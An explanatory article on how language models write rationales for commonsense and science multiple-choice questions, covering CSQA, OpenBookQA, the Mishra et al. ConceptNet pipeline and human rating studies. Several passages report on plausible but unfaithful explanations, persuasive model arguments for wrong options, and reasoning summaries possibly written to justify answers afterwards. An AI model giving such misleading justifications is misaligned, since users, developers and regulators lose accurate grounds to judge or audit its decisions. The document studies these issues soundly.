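# Language models as rationalizers of knowledge questions, and how their explanations are judged

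## What is a rationale, and what can it be expected to do?

A rationale is a short text that gives reasons for an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write one on request for nearly any answer to a question about the world, including a wrong one. Researchers study these texts as part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems' decisions understandable to people. Much of their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about everyday life and elementary science. These questions have an answer key, so researchers can check an answer separately from the reasons given for it.

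### Questions that need outside knowledge

Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, used questions from two datasets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. These questions are called "knowledge-intensive" because answering them requires facts about the world that their wording doesn't supply.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) introduces CSQA, a dataset of 12,247 questions with five options each. Crowd-workers wrote the questions with the help of ConceptNet, a knowledge graph, which is a collection of statements that each join two words or phrases by a labelled relation. "A dog has a tail", for instance, becomes the triple (dog, HasA, tail). The version that *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes has over 21 million of these links and 36 core relations, among them Causes, UsedFor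 and AtLocation. Its contents come from volunteers, reference works such as Wiktionary, and games that collect common knowledge from their players.

Workers writing CSQA questions were given one source concept and three target concepts that all bear the same relation to it. For *river* and the relation AtLocation, the targets were *waterfall*, *bridge* and *valley*. The worker wrote three questions, each with a different target as its only right answer, then added two wrong options to each question, one with the same relation to the source and one made up. Four of the five options therefore fit the ConceptNet relation equally well, and the question's wording has to distinguish the right one. People answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, against 55.9% for the best model of 2018. In 2024, Mishra and colleagues cited systems that scored 89.4%.

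OpenBookQA (OBQA) is modeled on open-book exams. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) paired 5,957 four-option questions with a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. A fact from the book generally isn't enough to answer a question. For example, one question asks which of four things would let the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. The book says that metal conducts heat, but the reader has to know that steel is a metal. Human accuracy is close to 92%.

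### Three rationales for one answer

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) reproduces this CSQA question: "What is the result of applying for job?" The options are *anxiety and fear*, *increased workload*, *praise*, *less sleep* and *being employed*. The gold answer, the one marked correct in the key, is *being employed*. The other four are distractors.

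One way to explain an answer is to mark the words in the question that mattered, here perhaps "applying for job". In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call such marks highlights and distinguish them from free-text explanations, which can use words and facts that don't appear in the question. Commonsense questions need free-text explanations because the fact that explains the answer (employers hire people who apply) is missing from the question. Some researchers have used "rationale" for highlights, and others have objected to the word because it suggests a human-like intent. Mishra and colleagues use it for free-text explanations, the kind that chatbot users see.

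Wiegreffe and colleagues compare three free-text rationales for *being employed*. The shortest is "being employed applying for job". It comes from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They showed each crowd-worker a question, its options and the gold answer, and asked "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although no model had predicted anything. Only one worker explained each question. Software rejected texts of fewer than four words and texts that merely copied part of the question or an option. The job rationale seems to have passed because it combined the two. Rajani and colleagues concede that many of the explanations are noisy, but they wanted them mainly for training a language model and found them good enough for that.

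The second rationale comes from ECQA, a later and more careful collection by Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*. It reads: "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed." A further sentence adds that applying "may not result in the other options". Annotators at a private firm wrote explanations for 10,962 CSQA questions by listing facts in favour of the gold answer and facts against the other options, then joining them into a paragraph. The paragraphs average 49.5 words, against 6.8 for CoS-E. Three judges compared the two collections on 100 questions and found the ECQA explanation better overall about 92% of the time.

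GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the third rationale: "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome."

### Corroboration and refutation

GPT-3's sentence supports the gold answer but doesn't address the other options. This is a gap, because applying for a job can also result in anxiety and fear, and a sentence saying so would be just as true. Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question means claiming that it is better than the rest, so a full rationale needs both corroboration, which supports the chosen option, and refutation, which explains why the others are worse. Aggarwal and colleagues made this a formal requirement for ECQA, where an explanation has to be "refutation complete", as well as comprehensive, coherent and free of redundant material. Mishra and colleagues adopted the same standard and left CoS-E out of their comparison because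 it doesn't meet it.

Refutation is especially important in CSQA because of how the dataset was built. One example written by Mishra and colleagues is about what a waiter will do at the end of your meal. According to ConceptNet, a waiter can present a bill, set a table, serve food and serve a meal, and each of these facts supports a different option. Only the refutation in the accompanying rationale, that waiters do the other things before or during the meal, identifies the answer. Another question, from ECQA, is where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options *outside*, *park*, *roof*, *tree* and *air*. The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and on a roof or in a tree once play is over. It thereby takes into account the words "in play", which determine the answer.

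A sentence in the refutation slot doesn't necessarily refute the other options. ECQA's claim that applying for a job "may not result in the other options" is true, but applying may not result in being employed either. Good refutations seem to be harder to write than good corroborations, even for paid annotators under quality control. When judges checked a sample of ECQA, they gave full marks to the supporting facts for 83% of the questions and to the refuting facts for 67%.

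### Four questions about the same text

People who ask whether a rationale is "good" may be asking whether the answer is right, whether the rationale's statements are true and support the answer, whether the rationale convinces its readers, or whether it shows what led the model to the answer. The job question is enough to show that these four meanings differ.

A benchmark counts an answer as right if it matches the gold answer, which can itself be wrong. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, had people rate the options of 125 CSQA questions one at a time, from impossible to very likely. In 22.4% of the questions, the gold answer did not get the highest average rating. When people saw all the options together, though, the majority chose the gold answer over 87% of the time. Still, a model that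 misses the gold answer on a CSQA question has sometimes picked a defensible option, and its rationale may be defensible too.

Whether a rationale is true and whether it supports the answer need separate checks. GPT-3's "which is a positive outcome" is true, but it doesn't show that employment is the result of applying. ECQA's statement that an interview "results in being employed" would support the answer if it were true, but interviews often don't lead to a job.

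How convincing a rationale is depends on the reader. All three crowd-workers who compared GPT-3's rationale with the one from CoS-E preferred GPT-3's, and two out of three preferred it to ECQA's, although ECQA's is the only one that mentions the other options. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that in a medical case, technical vocabulary might win over a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Even on common-sense questions, which need no specialist knowledge, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that model-written arguments for wrong options raised people's ratings of those options. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports a similar effect.

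GPT-3 didn't choose the answer *being employed*, so its explanation couldn't reveal what led the model to that answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it the gold answer along with the question, because raters in pilot studies tended to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the answer. They also found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations of gold answers to questions it had got wrong, so a model can evidently justify an answer well without being able to find it.

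### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers call the last two properties plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg took both definitions from earlier work. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

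Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. They singled out systems that learn to write explanations by imitating human ones. Such training rewards plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

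Jacovi and Goldberg argued that asking people whether an explanation looks faithful is useless, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They also rejected testing faithfulness by whether explanations improve people's decisions. If a system highlighted random content words whenever its answer was right and random punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, the highlights would improve users' decisions without showing them how the system works. They argued that a test of faithfulness should not use the correct answers either, since a model's wrong answers have causes too. They expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and asked researchers to measure faithfulness as a matter of degree.

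Suppose a model picks *anxiety and fear* because its training text is full of nervous applicants, and its rationale cites this association. The answer is wrong according to the answer key, but the rationale is faithful. Suppose another model picks *being employed* because it favours whichever option comes last, and then writes GPT-3's sentence about a positive outcome. The answer is right, and the rationale is true and fairly convincing but unfaithful. A faithful rationale would have to mention the habit of picking the last option, which nobody would accept as a reason to believe the answer.

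Mishra and colleagues use "faithful" differently, to describe a rationale that explains whatever the question-answering system predicted, right or wrong. In their sense, a rationale for *anxiety and fear* is faithful if the system chose that option, even if the reasons it gives did not affect the choice. They acknowledge that such rationales may not fully reflect the system's behaviour.

Different people need different things from a rationale. Users often have little else to judge a single answer by, and Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that a justification can persuade users without helping them judge the answer. Developers use explanations to find bugs and biases, so an unfaithful one can lead them to fix the wrong thing. Regulators and others who oversee automated decisions need the actual grounds for a decision to audit it or to let the affected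 person contest it.

### Who writes the rationale, and when

How much a rationale can reveal about an answer depends on where it comes from. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-3.5 explains answers chosen by QAGNN, a system that combines a language model with ConceptNet. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the options, QAGNN's choice and some facts from ConceptNet, but no record of QAGNN's calculations. The researchers retrieved the facts with QAGNN's own method, so the rationale may well cite something that QAGNN used, but GPT-3.5 receives no information about which facts affected QAGNN's choice.

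In a second arrangement, a model answers and then explains its own answer. Rajani and colleagues called this "rationalization" and did not treat the resulting texts as commonsense reasoning, because the model had already answered when it wrote them. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can report how it chose its answer, because it produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process went. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations do help to predict a model's behaviour, although some are badly misleading.

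In the remaining arrangement, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as in today's chain-of-thought prompting. Rajani and colleagues tried an early version, which they called "reasoning". A language model wrote an explanation from the question and options alone, and a separate classifier took it as input before choosing an answer. Accuracy on CSQA's development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. Text that precedes an answer can therefore change it, which a rationale written afterwards cannot do. Finding out whether the reasons in the text are the ones that decided the answer requires tests on the model itself.

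## How does a language model produce a rationale for a knowledge question?

A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Researchers can influence the result by training the model on explanations, changing the text it continues, or generating several rationales and keeping one. Mishra and colleagues changed only the text, giving GPT-3.5 another system's answer, some facts from ConceptNet and a few explanations of their own to imitate. Most of these choices address problems found in earlier work.

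### Training on human explanations

In 2019, Rajani and colleagues taught a model to explain by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of the desired text. The model was GPT, a predecessor of GPT-3, and the examples were the CoS-E explanations. To train it to explain a known answer, they wrote out the question, the options and the answer, added the word "because", and ended with the crowd-worker's explanation. To train it to explain before anyone had answered, they left out the answer and wrote "commonsense says" in place of "because". In both cases the training maximized

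Σᵢ log P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋ₖ, …, eᵢ₋₁, C)

where eᵢ is the i-th token of the human explanation, C is the text that precedes the explanation, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account. Raising this sum makes the crowd-worker's exact words more probable. The formula has no term for whether the explanation is true or supports the answer. Rajani and colleagues also used BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human-written text, to help decide which version of the model to keep. So the model learned to write like a CoS-E worker, and many CoS-E workers wrote poor explanations. Better ones are expensive to collect, and a new subject may need a new collection.

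### A few examples in a prompt

GPT-3 made it possible to skip this training because it could often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text that it continues. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote prompts with 8 to 24 examples, each consisting of a question, its gold answer and an explanation. Each prompt ended with a new question and its gold answer, and GPT-3 wrote the explanation.

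The quality of the examples matters a great deal because there are so few of them. Wiegreffe and colleagues first took 115 explanations from each existing dataset, and GPT-3 reproduced their faults. When the examples came from CoS-E, it kept producing the misspelled phrase "rivers flow trough valleys". The researchers then wrote their own explanations for the same 115 questions and had crowd-workers compare GPT-3's output from the different prompts. The workers preferred the output from the researchers' examples 74.7% of the time and the output from ECQA examples 15.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. In the comparison with CoS-E, the preference was 79.6% to 6.9%.

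Mishra and colleagues cite this result as their reason for writing their own examples. The style of all these rationales, including what counts as a sufficient reason, therefore comes from a few researchers.

### Writing five and keeping one

Even with the better prompts, all three raters accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for CSQA. GPT-3 had written these by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one text per prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues then generated four more explanations for each question by choosing tokens partly at random. All three raters accepted only 25.1% of these, but 79.5% of the questions now had at least one unanimously accepted explanation among the five. GPT-3 could therefore usually write an acceptable explanation, but Wiegreffe and colleagues still needed a way to identify it.

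To select explanations that people would accept, the researchers trained a filter on people's verdicts. They generated five explanations for each of 991 further CSQA questions and asked three people to accept or reject each one. With the verdicts they already had, this gave them about 6,200 explanations and 19,000 individual ratings, and they kept a fifth of the data for testing. The best filter was a fine-tuned version of T0-3B, a language model much smaller than GPT-3. It took the question, the gold answer and one explanation as input and estimated whether people would accept the explanation. In training, an explanation counted as acceptable if at least two of the three people accepted it, but in testing all three had to. For a new question, the system returned the highest-scoring of the five explanations.

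On the test questions, the filter picked an explanation that all raters accepted 59.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a random pick and 52.0% for picking the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. Perfect selection would have reached 82.0%, because the other questions had no unanimously accepted explanation among their five. A version of the filter that saw only the explanation, without the question or the answer, reached 47.3%. Raters' verdicts therefore seem to depend partly on features of the wording that have little to do with the question.

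One test question asks where there would be an auditorium with only a single person speaking, and the gold answer is *university campus*. GPT-3's most probable explanation was that auditoriums are for lectures and that a single speaker is probably giving one. This is sensible but does not mention a campus. The filter instead selected one about auditoriums on university campuses, where lectures often take place.

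On the 156 CSQA questions where the filter chose another explanation over the greedy one, raters found that its choices contained more new information and supported the answer more, but were less grammatical and less factual. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained the filter to predict whether people would accept an explanation, and people sometimes accept one that is more informative but slightly less factual.

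### How QAGNN chooses an answer

GPT-3 had to supply the facts itself. Mishra and colleagues wanted to supply them from ConceptNet instead, which QAGNN also used to choose the answers. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes how QAGNN works.

QAGNN scores one option at a time. For the job question and the option *being employed*, it first finds the entries in ConceptNet that match words in the question and the option. It then collects the entries on paths of at most two links between them. Many of these have nothing to do with the question, so a language model called RoBERTa estimates how probable each entry's name is, given the question and the option, and QAGNN keeps the 200 highest-scoring entries.

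Next, QAGNN adds a node that stands for the question and option as a whole and links it to the matching entries. Each node has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. In five rounds, every node updates its vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. The weights, known as attention weights, depend partly on the type of relation and on RoBERTa's relevance scores. This part is the graph neural network that gives the system its name. At the end, QAGNN computes

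p(a | q) ∝ exp(MLP(z_LM, z_GNN, g))

Here a is the option and q is the question. The term z_LM is RoBERTa's representation of the text of both, z_GNN is the final vector of the added node, and g is a summary of the rest of the graph. MLP is a small neural network that turns these three into a single score. QAGNN's answer is the option with the highest probability.

Because the formula includes z_LM, RoBERTa can influence the answer without going through ConceptNet. Yasunaga and colleagues report that RoBERTa alone answered 68.7% of their CSQA test questions correctly, compared with 73.4% for QAGNN. On OBQA, the graph raised accuracy from 64.8% to 67.8%, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs. RoBERTa alone would probably have correctly answered most of the questions that QAGNN gets right. A rationale that cites a ConceptNet fact may therefore cite something that had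 little effect on the answer.

QAGNN's attention weights leave some record of how it used the graph. Yasunaga and colleagues followed the strongest weights for a question about an elevator and a basement, and found a route through *building* to the answer, *office building*. It is debatable whether such routes explain an answer, but they do come from the calculation that produced it. Mishra and colleagues' pipeline doesn't pass these routes on.

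### From an answer to a rationale

Once QAGNN has answered, the pipeline goes back to ConceptNet and retrieves facts for all the options, including the rejected ones. RoBERTa again ranks the results, and the pipeline keeps only the top five facts per option because text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Mishra and colleagues used, could handle only 4,097 tokens at a time.

ConceptNet stores its facts as triples, so the pipeline turns each one into a sentence. For the question about what a waiter does at the end of your meal, the prompt includes "waiter can typically do present bill" and "restaurant generally causes bill". The second sentence is odd in both meaning and wording, but the prompt presents both sentences to GPT-3.5 in the same way.

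Retrieval can also miss the fact that a question depends on. The crowd-workers who wrote CSQA didn't see which ConceptNet relation joined their concepts, and Talmor and colleagues note that the workers often asked about a different connection. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from the relation AtLocation, which is about where things are, but the question is about a social convention.

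The prompt begins with five worked examples, which the pipeline draws at random from a pool of 40 that the researchers wrote for each dataset. Each example lists the question, the options, the selected answer and the facts. The researchers then added a short topic, a passage headed "Why?" that supports the answer, and a passage headed "Why not other options?". The topic for the waiter question is "Restaurant Service after meal", which includes the detail needed to rule out the other options. Mishra and colleagues chose this layout after trying about six layouts on ten training questions.

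The new question comes last, in the same format, and GPT-3.5 continues with a topic, a corroboration and a refutation. The temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, is set to zero, so decoding is again greedy. GPT-3.5 generates only one candidate, which is not filtered. Software then removes the topic and the headings and joins the corroboration and refutation.

Mishra and colleagues print a rationale for a CSQA question that asks what a bean bag chair should sit on. The rationale for *floor* is that a bean bag chair "is generally located in a floor". The wrong preposition appears to come from the sentence template, in which AtLocation becomes "is generally located in". According to the refutation, the chair could also be in a house, a den or a family room, but the floor is the most common place. The facts shown in the published prompt describe where a thing is or what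 it does and don't compare options, so GPT-3.5 has to generate its own reason why one option is better than another.

### The job question, step by step

ConceptNet has plenty of facts relevant to the question "What is the result of applying for job?" A page from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists ConceptNet's statements about applying for a job, with the words reduced to their dictionary forms. The listed effects include "be employ", "anxiety and fear" and "increase workload", which match three of the question's five answer options. Given how CSQA was built, ConceptNet should also have a similar fact for either *praise* or *less sleep*.

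Suppose that QAGNN picks *being employed*. The facts about causes are real, but the rationale here is only an illustration of what the pipeline might produce:

> The answer is being employed because applying for a job generally causes being employed. While applying for a job can also cause anxiety and fear or an increased workload, these are side effects and not the result that applicants are hoping for.

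Now suppose that QAGNN picks *anxiety and fear*. The prompt would be nearly the same, since it contains facts about every option whichever one QAGNN selects. Only the selected answer would change. Another illustration:

> The answer is anxiety and fear because applying for a job generally causes anxiety and fear. While applying for a job can also lead to being employed, many applicants face rejection, so employment is a less certain result.

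The second rationale is arguably more careful, and ConceptNet supports its point about rejection. ConceptNet gives each fact a weight. It lists rejection as an effect of applying for a job with a weight of 4.47, and "getting a job" with a higher weight of 7.48, credited to twelve contributors. The sentences in the published prompt don't include weights, though, so "generally causes" would introduce both effects.

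Mishra and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their prompt forces GPT-3.5 to support the predicted option and refute the correct one whenever QAGNN is wrong. They later tried a preliminary step that withholds the rationale if GPT-3.5 disagrees with QAGNN's answer.

### How much of the rationale comes from ConceptNet?

Grounding a rationale means tying its statements to retrieved facts. To measure grounding, Mishra and colleagues checked only the corroboration, because ConceptNet is more likely to contain facts about the right answer than arguments against the wrong ones. They paired each retrieved fact about the answer with each sentence of the corroboration and scored every pair with BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are by comparing vectors for their words. They then ran the most similar pair through an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one statement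 follows from another. They counted the rationale as grounded if the model predicted that the sentence followed from the fact.

By this measure, 80.4% of the CSQA rationales and 38% of the OBQA rationales were grounded. Only the higher figure appears in the body of the paper, as "up to 80.4%", and the lower one is in an appendix. Mishra and colleagues attribute the difference to ConceptNet, which collects common knowledge rather than scientific knowledge. One OBQA rationale is that rainbows follow rain because raindrops refract sunlight, a fact GPT-3.5 may well have had to supply itself.

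In about four out of five CSQA rationales, at least one supporting sentence follows from a retrieved fact, assuming the entailment model judged correctly. A rationale can meet this lenient criterion with one grounded sentence and two false ones. The measure also ignores the refutation, which often settles a CSQA question. It can undercount grounded rationales too, because it tests only the most similar pair and so misses a sentence that follows from a fact in different words or from two facts taken together.

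It also can't show that the facts in the prompt made a difference. GPT-3.5's training text surely contained many waiters who bring the bill, and the model might have written the same sentence without ConceptNet. Generating rationales with and without the retrieved facts would test this, but none of the three studies in the paper does so. Mishra and colleagues compare their results with those of Wiegreffe and colleagues, who used no retrieved facts, but Mishra's team also used a newer model and added refutations. They acknowledge that the newer model may account for some of the improvement.

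Grounding doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either. Mishra and colleagues measured it only for correct predictions, but the illustrative rationale for the wrong answer *anxiety and fear* should easily count as grounded, since its first sentence repeats a fact from ConceptNet almost word for word.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that grounding makes rationales more insightful, meaning that they add new information. But crowd-workers in their study rated the OBQA rationales as more insightful than the CSQA ones, even though less than half as many were grounded. A likely reason is that ConceptNet mostly contains things people already know. Mishra and colleagues call their measurements initial and ask for a stronger measure that covers several pairs and includes the refutation.

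### Rationales in current systems

By 2026, text-davinci-003 is several generations out of date, and chatbot users are more likely to see links to web pages than explanations drawn from a fixed knowledge graph, which are rare. A chatbot with web search fetches pages, adds passages from them to its prompt, and writes an answer that cites the pages. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, and Mishra and colleagues place their own pipeline in the same family of methods. Web pages enter the prompt before the model answers, so they can change the answer, whereas the pipeline retrieves facts for GPT-3.5 after QAGNN has selected an answer. A link also gives readers something to check, unlike a phrase such as "commonsense suggests", though the linked page may not support the claim.

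Many current models also write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that DeepSeek R1 makes its whole trace available, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only what appears to be a summary. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models show a commentary that is separate from the trace. Palod and colleagues think the models may write this commentary after the answer, to justify it.

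Summarizing a reasoning trace can also leave out reasons. On the job question, a model might go back and forth between *being employed* and *anxiety and fear* in its trace before choosing one. A summary that included only the argument for the chosen answer would not show that the decision was close.

Palod and colleagues produced several of these texts for the same answers to compare their effects on readers. DeepSeek R1 answered difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, producing both the answers and the traces. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, summarized the traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote explanations that argued for R1's answers. DeepSeek V3 was justifying another model's choice, as in the work of Mishra and colleagues, but without retrieved facts.

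DeepSeek V3 also wrote a version that argues both for and against R1's answer, which gives readers reasons to doubt that answer. An ECQA-style refutation argues only against the options the model rejected.

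## Do people prefer model-written rationales, and what do their ratings reward?

When the answer is right, crowd-workers usually prefer a model's rationale to one written by another crowd-worker. The strength of this preference depends on the model's prompt, the instructions to raters and the quality of the human-written rationales. The reasons for it are harder to establish, because raters often gave the same rationale different marks.

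### Head to head with crowd-workers

Wiegreffe and colleagues showed each rater a CSQA question, its gold answer and two explanations, one from GPT-3 and one from an existing dataset, and asked which explained the answer better or whether they were equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 250 questions. When GPT-3's prompt contained examples from ECQA, raters preferred its explanation 34.4% of the time and ECQA's 52.7%. When the prompt contained the researchers' own examples, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation 45.7% of the time and the dataset's 44.5%. Adding the filter, which keeps one of five candidate explanations, raised GPT-3's share to 70.1%.

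CoS-E's explanations fared much worse against GPT-3's. People preferred GPT-3's by 44.8% to 20.3% even when the prompt contained CoS-E's own explanations, and by 93.5% to 2.9% with the filter. A preference for model-written text therefore means little unless one knows who wrote the alternative. Human explanations can be quite vague. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a study of unusual scenes, human-written explanations averaged 2.29 out of 5 for specificity, while model-written ones averaged 3.46.

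Mishra and colleagues compared rationales from GPT-3.5 and ECQA, again on 250 questions with three raters each. The raters saw the question with all its options, QAGNN's answer and the two rationales in random order, and chose one rationale. They probably chose GPT-3.5's about 62% of the time. The main text reports 67.2% for GPT-3.5 and 37.8% for ECQA, which add up to 105% instead of 100%. The 67.2 seems to be a misprint for 62.2, which would correct the total. An appendix gives 61.8% and 38.2%, which do add up to 100%.

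| Model's rationale, compared with ECQA's | Model preferred | ECQA preferred | Tie | Model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, examples from ECQA | 34.4% | 52.7% | 12.9% | 39% |
| GPT-3, researchers' examples | 45.7% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 51% |
| GPT-3, researchers' examples and filter | 70.1% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5, ConceptNet facts and refutation | 61.8% | 38.2% | none | 62% |

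Mishra and colleagues compare their result with the 45.7% and call the increase substantial. But the model, the example rationales, the retrieved facts and the refutation all changed between the two studies, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. GPT-3 with the filter had already done better against ECQA, with no facts from ConceptNet and no refutations by design.

The later study also changed what raters saw. Wiegreffe and colleagues had hidden the other answer options because they found it hard to judge an explanation when another option looked equally good. Without those options, ECQA's remarks about them would have seemed irrelevant, and the researchers acknowledge a possible slight bias against ECQA. Raters in the later study could see the options that ECQA's explanations refuted, so they probably judged ECQA more fairly.

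The question about what a bean bag chair should sit on illustrates the raters' choice. ECQA's rationale ends by ruling out "anything else from the other options" without giving a reason against any of them. GPT-3.5's rationale lists all four other options and explains why the floor is a better answer, but it is longer, at 53 words compared with ECQA's 34.

### What the preferred rationales scored well on

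Mishra and colleagues also asked their raters to score both rationales from 1 to 7 on seven aspects. Sufficiency is whether the rationale is enough to justify the choice, and supportiveness is how far it supports the answer. Convincingness applies only to the refutation. Insightfulness is the amount of new information, and conciseness is the lack of repetition. An appendix gives the average scores separately by which side raters preferred.

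| Aspect | GPT-3.5 preferred: GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 preferred: ECQA | ECQA preferred: GPT-3.5 | ECQA preferred: ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 5.34 | 4.63 | 4.35 | 4.81 |
| Insightfulness | 5.02 | 3.94 | 4.36 | 4.33 |
| Conciseness | 3.78 | 3.90 | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| Convincingness of the refutation | 5.31 | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.73 |
| Sufficiency | 5.38 | 4.17 | 4.43 | 4.69 |
| Supportiveness | 5.44 | 4.53 | 4.51 | 4.69 |
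| Understandability | 5.35 | 4.73 | 4.40 | 4.83 |

When the two groups are weighted by size, GPT-3.5 leads by 0.6 to 0.7 points on insightfulness, sufficiency and convincingness, by about 0.5 on supportiveness, and by about 0.25 on factuality and understandability. It trails by about 0.3 on conciseness. Raters who preferred ECQA's rationale still gave GPT-3.5's the same score for new information. They marked it down most for repetition and factuality.

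Raters had no sources to consult, so the factuality scores reflect their impressions. A fluent false statement about everyday life can get a high score if it sounds right.

The aspects did not predict preference well. Mishra and colleagues computed Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two orderings match. For GPT-3.5's rationales, six of the aspects had correlations of 0.21 to 0.29 with preference, and conciseness had 0.08. For ECQA's rationales, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.17.

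Wiegreffe and colleagues had other raters judge explanations one at a time. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-3's explanations of gold answers averaged 0.5 for acceptability and ECQA's averaged 0.1, so roughly 75% and 55% of the individual verdicts were favourable. Yet the same GPT-3 explanations had only tied with ECQA's in the direct comparison. Raters also found that ECQA's explanations contained more new information (0.6 against 0.1) and supported the answer more (0.7 against 0.5).

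Grammar may account for part of the difference. GPT-3 scored 1.0 for grammar and ECQA 0.1, though raters in the direct comparison were told to ignore minor errors. Raters also tended to find too much information in ECQA's explanations, which is unsurprising if they couldn't see the options that half of the text was about.

### Acceptability on its own

Raters can prefer one text to another even when both are poor, so Mishra and colleagues ran a second study in which new raters saw one GPT-3.5 rationale at a time and scored its overall acceptability from 1 to 7. Three raters again scored each of the 250 rationales for CSQA and 250 for OBQA. The averages were 5.83 for CSQA and 5.89 for OBQA, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 1.50.

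Raters scored the rationales well on most aspects for both datasets. The exceptions were insightfulness and conciseness, which they rated positively for OBQA but neutral or worse for CSQA. Raters therefore accepted many CSQA rationales that they found repetitive and not very informative.

The correlations with acceptability were much higher than those with preference. Sufficiency had the highest correlation, at 0.76 for CSQA and 0.80 for OBQA, followed by the convincingness of the refutation, at 0.70 and 0.80. Conciseness correlated at 0.09 for CSQA and 0.60 for OBQA. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people's expectations of how much information a rationale should give vary more for subjective commonsense questions than for science questions.

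On this reading, raters reward a rationale that seems to settle the question, and on commonsense questions they don't mind repetition. That is plausible, but in the OBQA study every aspect correlated with acceptability at 0.60 or higher, including grammar at 0.62. Grammar is unlikely to be why raters accepted one rationale over another, because nearly all of them were grammatical. Raters who liked a rationale may have given it high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The agreement between raters can help check this.

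### Krippendorff's alpha

Both teams measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much raters of the same item disagreed. Dₑ is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and shuffled ratings give about 0. A negative alpha means raters of the same item disagreed more than they would if the ratings were shuffled.

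Suppose two raters each accept or reject ten rationales and disagree about two of them, so Dₒ is 0.2. They both accept four of the other eight and both reject the remaining four, so 10 of the 20 ratings are acceptances and 10 are rejections. Dₑ, the probability that two ratings drawn at random differ, is 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.526, so alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 0.526 = 0.62.

Now suppose that both raters accept all eight of the rationales they agree about, and again disagree about the other two. There are 18 acceptances and 2 rejections, so Dₑ is 2 × 18 × 2 / (20 × 19) = 0.189, and alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 0.189 = −0.06. The raters agree about eight rationales out of ten in both cases, but alpha is much lower in the second because nearly every rating is the same, and shuffled ratings would agree about as often.

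### What an alpha of 0.12 to 0.15 means

Raters often disagreed when comparing GPT-3.5 and ECQA rationales, with an alpha of 0.13. Preferences split 61.8% to 38.2%, so two raters would differ 47% of the time by chance. The alpha implies that two raters of the same pair differed 41% of the time, and that all three raters agreed on only about 38% of the questions, compared with 29% by chance.

For acceptability, alpha was 0.12 for CSQA and 0.15 for OBQA. If alpha is read as the reliability of a single rating, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of three ratings:

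3 × 0.12 / (1 + 2 × 0.12) = 0.29

The same calculation gives a reliability of 0.35 for OBQA, where 1 would mean a perfectly repeatable average. Three new raters would probably rank the rationales quite differently, so the scores are a poor guide to which rationales are good.

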